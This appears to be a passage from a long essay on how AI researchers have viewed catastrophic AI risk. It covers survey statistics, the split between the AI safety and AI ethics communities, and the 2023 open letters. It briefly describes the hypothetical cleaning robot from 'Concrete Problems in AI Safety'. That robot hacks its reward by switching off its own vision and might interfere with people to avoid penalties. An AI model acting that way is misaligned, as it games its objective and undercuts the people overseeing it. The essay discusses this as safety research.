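An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. The two dates can't both be right, and Grace's team says it isn't clear why they differ so much. People may picture something like translating a page when asked about tasks, and a surgeon or a priest when asked about occupations. Anybody who quotes 2042 as the researchers' forecast is therefore choosing the earlier of two answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*,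 which reworks the 2023 data, recommends combining the two answers and showing how widely individuals disagree.

The Forecasting Research Institute had a different wording problem with its expert panel, LEAP. It asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but a forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after complaints, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

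The question about extinction is also easy to misread. In January 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The question the researchers answered also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

### Five per cent or sixteen

That 5 per cent was also a median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean for the same question as 16.2 per cent. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 per cent, the median is the middle answer, 5, and the mean is 81 ÷ 5 = 16.2. If the highest answer rises from 55 to 95, the mean rises to 24.2 and the median stays at 5.

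The median describes a typical researcher's estimate. The mean is better for calculating expected deaths if one trusts every researcher equally, because a few high estimates ought to count for a lot in that calculation.

The median also has a weakness, because people like round numbers. Few are likely to answer 7, so the median tends to jump. Between 2023 and 2024 it doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3. With three versions of the 2024 question combined, 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or more. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5 instead, the combined median would have been below 10. Opinion had shifted, but probably by less than the doubling suggests.

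The answers are further apart than either figure shows. A quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, took this to mean that the field "can't agree on anything".

### The people who didn't answer

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. This may have pushed the estimates up, since someone who finds the subject silly may delete the email, as Dreyfus more or less did. But AI Impacts also believes that it reached too few people at the companies building the most advanced systems, because they publish less than they used to. Those people might have raised the estimates, since in interviews by Field and colleagues, company staff were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were. Self-selection can make a large difference.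 When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a nearly identical question, the median answer was around 50 per cent.

Of the 1,489 people who answered the survey's extinction questions, 51 per cent, or about 760, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Even if every other researcher invited thought the chance was zero, which is very unlikely, those 760 would still be nearly 4 per cent of everyone invited. At least hundreds of published researchers therefore see a serious chance of catastrophe, whereas in 2008 the concern was mostly limited to a few outsiders.

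The surveys can't show that the researchers are right. Nobody has a record of predicting events that have never happened, and where researchers do have a record, it is poor. Between 2016 and 2024 the date they forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years closer, getting closer with each new survey. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches were most likely to lead to human-level AI, more respondents chose cognitive science (48 per cent) than the two that later succeeded, artificial neural networks (40 per cent) and large datasets (36 per cent).

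### What worries researchers most

Cian O'Donovan and four colleagues at University College London thought that asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as people with special access to the future, and for using a question that hides how unsure they are. It also describes AI Impacts as focused on existential risk. In summer 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, and they analysed 4,260 replies. Their central, open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

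The most common answers were malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10), misinformation (9) and jobs (7). Only 3 per cent named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues saw this as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term dangers in public debate.

The 3 per cent figure shows what researchers put first, which is different from what they think could happen. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century may well worry more about fake videos in this year's election. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers, with separate categories for alignment and control (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent) and disempowerment (1 per cent). Added to existential risk, these come to about 10 per cent, or a little less if some answers fell into two categories. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concedes that the 3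 per cent "doesn't tell the full story". Merging categories also strengthens the opposing case, since malicious use and misuse together would reach 20 per cent.

Grace had already defended the probability questions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Every respondent in 2023 was asked two questions about outcomes like extinction, and four wordings gave similar results. The median was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the exact wording, but it doesn't answer O'Donovan's complaint, because people with no basis for a number may still give a consistent one.

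### The polls of 2026

Interviews with named researchers still make a better story than a representative survey. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, because it recruited through its own contacts and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

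In a larger exercise, published in June, MIT researchers took 272 specialists in AI risk through three rounds of anonymous ratings, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the specialists judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Either more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The participants were also not a cross-section of the field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 269 of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years and that nine worked at a frontier AI company.

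In the newest poll, the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and about 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 49 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29 per cent expected it to be bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping, which may be the same poll with the answers for slowing and stopping added together.

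Among the Cybernews respondents, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, while 52 per cent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. With 103 respondents, these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points even if Cybernews had picked people at random.

### Why they disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people, mostly academics, whether they agreed with the arguments themselves. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The respondents were about 10 per cent of those he had emailed. Many of the objections from 2015 were still popular. Forty-two per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, as Ng had argued. Thirty-seven per cent expected future AIs to be tools without goals or drives of their own, which is close to LeCun's view, and 35 per cent thought people could always turn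 off a badly behaved AI.

These beliefs tended to go together. Field describes two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, though people don't divide quite so neatly. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both, much as Dietterich and Horvitz had in 2015.

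Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. In his sample, 63 per cent of people had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew it better were less likely to think that people can always switch an AI off. But the correlation was only −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in that belief. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship programme that Field attended.

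Field ran one test that could separate these explanations. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. One was by Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, two were other warnings about technology, and the last was an ordinary news story that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading, and their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause, one might expect Russell's passage to change opinions more. But only 87 people finished, about 22 for each passage, so he could have detected only a large change.

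## 2016 to 2022: two research communities form

In January 2015, people who feared human extinction and people who worried about mortgage software could sign the same letter, but by 2022 they mostly belonged to two separate communities. Researchers and funders in the AI safety community focused on accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI. The AI ethics community focused on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI in use. Each had its own conferences and donors, and some prominent members of the ethics community had come to see the safety community as part of the problem.

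### Four workshops

The Obama administration held four public workshops on AI between May and July 2016. *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (Inside Privacy, 2016) lists their topics as law and governance, AI for social good, safety and control, and social and economic effects "in the Near-Term". Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all four. In *Transcript* (2016), Conn describes researchers who insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues, then discussed their own work in terms of control, transparency and bias. She thought these issues would matter just as much for advanced AI.

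She had an interest in finding common ground, but Oren Etzioni's opening talk supports her claim. Conn (2016) reports in *The White House Considers the Future of AI* that he told the first workshop there was plenty of time to deal with general AI, so people should concentrate on jobs and privacy. When an audience member questioned him, he added that software would behave more unexpectedly as it grew more complex.

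The government's own report came out in October. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints its main conclusion, that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The report argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund some longer-term research. This is a good argument for testing and monitoring AI systems, which help in either case. It doesn't cover measures that make sense only if the fears are justified, such as the limit on pretraining that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed ten years later.

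The AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and in the same submission called for a new, funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". President Obama told Wired that if general AI ever appeared on the horizon, whether over three decades or five, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out.

The last workshop became the first annual AI Now symposium. According to the AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium*, 100 experts spent a day behind closed doors discussing inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. Kate Crawford was one of the two founders of AI Now, which soon became a research institute at New York University.

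### A cleaning robot

In June 2016, the month of the safety workshop, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They tried to make long-term concerns respectable without discussing the long term. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

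- *Avoiding negative side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase, in the example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later borrowed.
- *Avoiding reward hacking*: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight*: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object it finds.
- *Safe exploration*: the robot should try out different ways of mopping, but not with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
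- *Robustness to distributional shift*: the robot has learned to clean offices, and its methods may be dangerous in a factory.

Side effects show why these problems are harder than they look. A programmer could take points off for broken vases, but the robot could also damage sockets, walls and much else in the room. More generally, the programmer could take points off for any change to the room, in proportion to the distance *d*(*s*<sub>now</sub>, *s*<sub>start</sub>) between its current and starting states. But then the robot would lose points when somebody drank a cup of coffee, so it would have a reason to stop them.

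A better method compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot then loses no points for the coffee, because the person would have drunk it anyway. But doing nothing can be harmful, for instance if the robot is holding a heavy box. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a difference, since a spinning fan is either always changing or not changing at all, depending on how the program describes it.

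Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for being in a position to do harm, such as when it carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. The best-known measure of an agent's influence counts how many distinct outcomes it can bring about. By that measure, a button that cuts off the power to a million homes counts for one bit, since the robot can only press it or not. A robot penalised for having options might also smash the vase now so that it can't break it later.

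None of this involves superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a productive discussion did not need extreme scenarios, which could make it speculative and imprecise. Two months later Amodei, who had just moved from Google to OpenAI, explained his reasons to Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risks, in the conversation that Conn introduced. He was glad that somebody was thinking about the scenarios Bostrom described, and thought they would result if a system more powerful than people had these same five problems. But he wanted problems he could test, so that each experiment would show which part of a worry was real. He called this a tactical difference with the safety community. A year later he said that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve present problems (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017).

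The tactic won praise from Etzioni, who had criticised Bostrom for years. He told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". His praise is little evidence that he had changed his mind about superintelligence, because the paper left out the claims he disputed. It also left out Yudkowsky's doubts about testing.

### Why researchers shrugged

After Bostrom spoke at the AAAI's 2016 conference in Phoenix, some attendees complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he didn't deserve. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, assumed that most shrugged and went back to work. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he asked whether they cared about the future of humanity and tried to explain his colleagues' lack of interest.

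He thought the main reason was that the field's history of broken promises had taught researchers to avoid anything that sounded like hype. They won respect by improving an algorithm for an established problem. Etzioni got a laugh in Phoenix by saying that Bostrom's talk contained no data, though he admitted the subject made this unavoidable. Dietterich asked what experiment could test whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

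Researchers also thought that several components of general intelligence were still missing. They had seen special-purpose methods succeed at chess, a supposedly decisive problem, and prove little use for anything else, so they had concluded that the hard problems must lie elsewhere. Conitzer pointed out that the recent progress might be different, because one family of methods, deep learning, was behind the advances in speech, vision, Atari games and Go. Most researchers had dismissed that work before it succeeded.

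Finally, AI researchers were used to thinking over short periods. Conitzer noted that the end of this century is about as far in the future as the time before Turing's 1936 paper on computation is in the past. Money may have added to the irritation. During the conference, somebody at another scientific meeting called for 10 per cent of the AI research budget to go to studying AI's effects on society.

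Conitzer's account explains why the field avoided the question of long-term safety but does not justify it, since most of his reasons concern professional incentives rather than the merits of the question. He used a grant from Musk's donation to study how machines could make ethical decisions. He admitted that researchers did not know how to approach superintelligence usefully, but concluded that those who knew most about AI "cannot be complacent". *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), which cites him, advised teachers that the singularity was probably unlikely but that the stakes were extremely high.

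### Asilomar again

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a sequel to its Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of them. One principle said that, since there was no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) quotes Dan Weld of the University of Washington, who agreed with this principle "as a scientist" but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was coming soon. He called that a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill people.

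Scott Alexander attended the conference and described it in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* on Slate Star Codex. One speaker described a junior researcher who studied AI safety in secret to hide it from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Alexander thought the conference had made the subject normal by putting an afternoon on superintelligence between sessions on weapons, bias and unemployment. He joked that it had persuaded everyone that everyone agreed, whether or not they did. He also considered most of the principles "generic platitudes", which helps to explain how they reached 90 per cent support.

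### Fairness and accountability

When Amodei told Baum how he became interested in safety, he mentioned a Google photo app that had labelled Black people as gorillas. He treated this as a case of distributional shift, saying that the program had learned mostly from pictures of white people and should have detected that the input was unfamiliar and responded cautiously. A researcher in AI ethics would also want to know who chose the pictures, why nobody had tested the app properly on Black people before its release, and what those mislabelled could do about it afterwards. Wired found in 2018 that Google had dealt with the problem by stopping the app from labelling anything a gorilla.

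The people asking those questions had been organising since before the open letter. In December 2014 Hardt and Barocas announced a workshop on programs that help make decisions about jobs, credit, schooling and policing (*Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, 2014). Similar workshops followed every year, and in February 2018 they grew into a conference in New York, now called ACM FAccT, which expected more than 450 people (ACM FAccT, 2018). Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented a study there of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs' error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

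Computer scientists had started the conference, but lawyers and sociologists became increasingly important to it. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), an attendee's account of the Barcelona meeting, describes new tracks for law and the social sciences and a session for criticism of the field itself. Some critics argued that engineering alone cannot make a program fair.

Programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend gave the clearest example. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such program, which American courts used, wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. The company that sold it replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. The program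 flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend, but 8 of the 80 in group B.

| | Will reoffend | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of the others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Group B | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 of 80, or 10% |

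A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone in the other group who will not reoffend. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no program that makes mistakes can catch the same share of reoffenders in each group, make its flags equally reliable, and wrongly flag the same share of people who will not reoffend. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters, and whether to trust the reoffending figures, which record who gets arrested rather than who reoffends.

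In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues generalised the point. Computer scientists work by abstraction, treating a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues named five traps this creates. In the court example, designers might forget that judges can ignore the score (the framing trap), sell the program to a place with different laws (portability), or mistake a formula for the whole meaning of fairness (formalism). They might also fail to foresee that judges will change how they work once they have a score (ripple effect), or never ask whether the court needed a program at all (solutionism). Selbst and colleagues advised designers to include people and institutions in what they design.

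Elkus had made a related objection to Russell in 2016, and it applies to accidents as well as unfairness. The cleaning robot is safer if the office staff have the authority to switch it off and its maker has to pay for any damage. But the technical work is still necessary. A court that sincerely wants a fair program has to measure the program's errors, the kind of measurement Buolamwini and Gebru had done.

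### Attempts at repair

Several people thought the two groups were quarrelling unnecessarily, as Baum had suggested in October 2016. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2018) called the groups "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed dividing researchers instead into "societalists", who develop AI for the good of society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society could then work together to persuade more researchers to care, do technical research like Amodei's that applies to any AI, and build lasting policies and government expertise. Baum also rewrote a passage of Crawford's *New York Times* article, replacing her complaint about fear of superintelligence with one about "intellectual triumphalism".

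His scheme leaves out companies that develop AI for profit, which soon mattered more than researchers motivated only by curiosity. He also said openly that talking about present harms was a good way to recruit people who might later care about the distant future. An ethics researcher reading that might wonder whether he saw her as an ally or a potential recruit.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), at Cambridge, called the divide a mistake. They argued that people worried about the long term should pay attention to present policies and collaborations, which could greatly affect later outcomes, and that people worried about the short term could learn from the other group's forecasting.

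Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused much of the trouble, because people used them to mean several things at once. They proposed four dimensions to replace the labels.

- *Capabilities*: does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts*: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
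- *Certainty*: does it concern problems that people understand well or speculative ones?
- *Extremity*: does it concern harms of every size or mainly the largest?

Each is a matter of degree. Capabilities and impacts describe what a piece of research is about, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought certainty and extremity were better understood as people's reasons for choosing it. The court program shows why capabilities and impacts need separating. It is a current system, but its effects may last for generations if its scores keep more people from one group in prison and their records then reduce their chances of work and their children's chances. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such problems because neither the "near-term" nor the "long-term" label fits them.

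They also asked people to state the beliefs behind their priorities. Some think we owe more to people alive now, or to the worst off, than to future generations. Others disagree about facts, such as how fast AI will improve or whether anybody can influence what happens in fifty years. They wrote that Etzioni and Bostrom had argued about when superintelligence would arrive, but that the two men really disagreed about whether work on it was important and feasible now.

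This is the most useful of the proposals, because it turns a quarrel between camps into questions that people can answer one at a time. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarised it approvingly and called the divide "artificial". But the summary mistakenly replaced "race dynamics", one of the long-term issues Prunkl and Whittlestone had listed, with "race relations". "Race dynamics" is the safety community's usual term for competition between developers who rush and cut corners.

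Clearer terms could not settle who got grants or whose problems came first. Most attempts at reconciliation also came from the long-term side. Baum directed an institute for catastrophic risk, ÓhÉigeartaigh worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) made another attempt, proposing an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal scholar's term for agreement among people who support the same policy for different reasons. By then the ethics community was in a more urgent dispute with Google.

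### Gebru leaves Google

Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and several others, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote a paper on the dangers of very large language models, and Google told Gebru to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she was fired. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, and the fairness conference suspended Google's sponsorship soon afterwards.

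The conference published the paper that March as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that training ever larger models used a great deal of energy and favoured companies that could afford it. They also argued that a huge amount of text is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI had collected the training text for its model GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. The title refers to the argument that a language model strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning, so readers supply the meaning themselves. One alarming example in the paper was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

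The image of the parrot no longer describes these models well, since they can now prove new theorems. The arguments in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" about energy, data and concentrated power don't depend on that image. Neither does the example of the arrest, because fluent mistakes are dangerous however the software produces them. The paper even raises a concern that the AI safety community shared, that companies were releasing systems nobody understood. But it also made the worry about superintelligence look confused, because if people only imagine that a model understands them, they may be imagining the danger too.

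Gebru's departure seemed to confirm what scholars of fairness had been arguing, because one of the largest AI companies had hired respected critics and then objected when they criticised the technology it was building. In December 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, so that its research wouldn't depend on a technology company.

### The quarrel over longtermism

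Much of the AI safety community's funding came from effective altruists. More and more of them had adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it.

Longtermism's fiercest critic was Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once written approvingly about the study of existential risk. Torres's 2021 Aeon essay *Against Longtermism* argued that anyone who compares present suffering with trillions of future lives will end up treating that suffering as trivial. It quoted Bostrom, who had written in 2002 that the worst wars and plagues were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". It also cited a dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Open Philanthropy. The dissertation suggested that saving a life in a rich country might matter more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because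 richer people's work has larger effects on the future. Torres feared that someone who accepted these views could justify almost any harm.

Defenders replied that other things are not equal, because saving a life costs far less in a poor country. Effective altruists were also still giving more to global health than to AI safety. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill wrote that people should not violate others' rights for the sake of the long term. But the extreme version Torres described did exist. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves had written in a 2019 draft that short-run effects could serve as little more than tie-breakers when judging an action, though they removed the sentence when they revised the paper. Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic also weaken the extreme version, and they don't depend on anybody acting on it. But none of this refutes the concern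 about AI, which doesn't depend on future generations if Carlsmith's odds are right.

Criticism also came from within the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected that a small group with unusual moral views was studying dangers on behalf of all humanity. Cremer reported that colleagues had warned them they could lose funding if they criticised leading effective altruists. This is better evidence than the 2015 guesses about motives, though it concerns what researchers feared, not what donors did. Effective altruists could reply that in 2022 they offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement.

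In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and had put about $500 million into Anthropic. A court later convicted him of fraud. Later that month, Gebru wrote in Wired that effective altruism was pushing "a dangerous brand of 'AI safety'". She argued that billionaires were paying for research on imaginary machines while the laboratories they supported, including OpenAI and Anthropic, raced to build the large models she had warned about. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, in the hope of influencing how it handled safety.

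Bankman-Fried's crimes are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and effective altruists were among his victims. Gebru's point about the laboratories is harder to answer, because money given for safety had helped to build organisations that then made AI more capable. Some people in the AI safety community made the same complaint. But Gebru and Torres later argued, in a 2024 paper, that the pursuit of general AI grew out of a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Like the arguments about class in 2015, this argument can weaken trust in the believers, but it can't show that they are wrong.

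The two sides were no longer looking for common projects. Open letters in 2023 warned of the dangers of advanced AI, and Sætra noted that members of the AI ethics community were "outraged" by the attention to existential risk. The many critics included Gebru, Bender and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded AI Now with Crawford.

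## 2023 to 2026: whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023, Gebru, Bender and the other critics made the distraction argument central to their case, claiming that attention to long-term AI risk takes money, talent or political will away from near-term harms. Crawford and Calo had made the same argument in 2016, when few people outside the field were discussing long-term risk. By 2023 newspapers and governments were discussing it, so more attention was at stake. Motives are hard to measure, but the distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, and researchers have since tested parts of it.

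### The letters of 2023

In late March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not. Musk signed the letter, and so did Yoshua Bengio, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The online count has since reached 31,810 signatures.

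Within days DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded, published a reply by her, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* together. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to identify machine-made text and images, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

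The pause letter did address some present harms. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda and take all the jobs, wanted companies to be liable for the harm their systems cause, and cited *Stochastic Parrots*. But they did not mention the workers who filter disturbing output from AI systems, or the artists whose pictures companies had used without permission. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made the complaint about government in particular, saying that the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Her comment is reproduced in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*.

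On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers evidently thought that extinction was the neglected subject, since they explained in the preface that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

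Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio were the most eminent scientists to sign. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Both had signed the mild letter of 2015, and by 2023 they had mainly changed their views on how soon the danger would come. Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In July Bengio told a US Senate committee that many top researchers, himself included, had moved their estimates for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to years or decades. LeCun did not change his mind. Hinton and Bengio had misjudged the pace of their own field before and could do so again, but critics could no longer say that only outsiders were worried.

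Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, answered Hinton by urging people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which helps technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Several machine learning researchers made a similar plea that month in The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, so the objection was not confined to the AI ethics community. Swoboda and colleagues also list Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, among the people who have used the distraction argument in the press, so Gebru and a technology executive were making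 the same point.

The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought Nature's editors had missed a basic rule of safety. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price took commercial flying as a crude standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, and he thought people should not accept a higher risk than that for a technology that threatens the species. Dismissing the worry therefore requires great certainty, and he doubted that the editors had the expertise to justify it.

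This is a good reply to anyone who calls the subject unworthy of serious discussion. But the editors also claimed that the discussion harms other causes, which could be true even if the danger were real. Price answered that people should care about both kinds of risk, and that the two groups should work together because time and money are limited. Brauner and Chan (2023) made a similar argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time magazine.

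### What would count as distraction

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) sums up the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms in one question: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Testing this argument requires comparing the attention present harms get with the attention they would have got if nobody had warned of extinction. Suppose funding for research on biased software rose from $10 million last year to $12 million this year. The increase wouldn't refute the argument if the research would have received $15 million without the warnings. A fall to $8 million wouldn't confirm it if a recession would have caused the same cut.

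People who make the argument also mean different things by "attention". It could be public concern, researchers' time, research money or legislation. A person can worry about two dangers at once, and a second worry may even reinforce the first. But researchers' hours and summit sessions are limited, so giving more of them to one subject is more likely to leave less for another.

### Public concern

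Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how talk of extinction affects public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a catastrophic threat, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,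 how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, they should also have lowered the ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table gives every estimate in the article of the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms.

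| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
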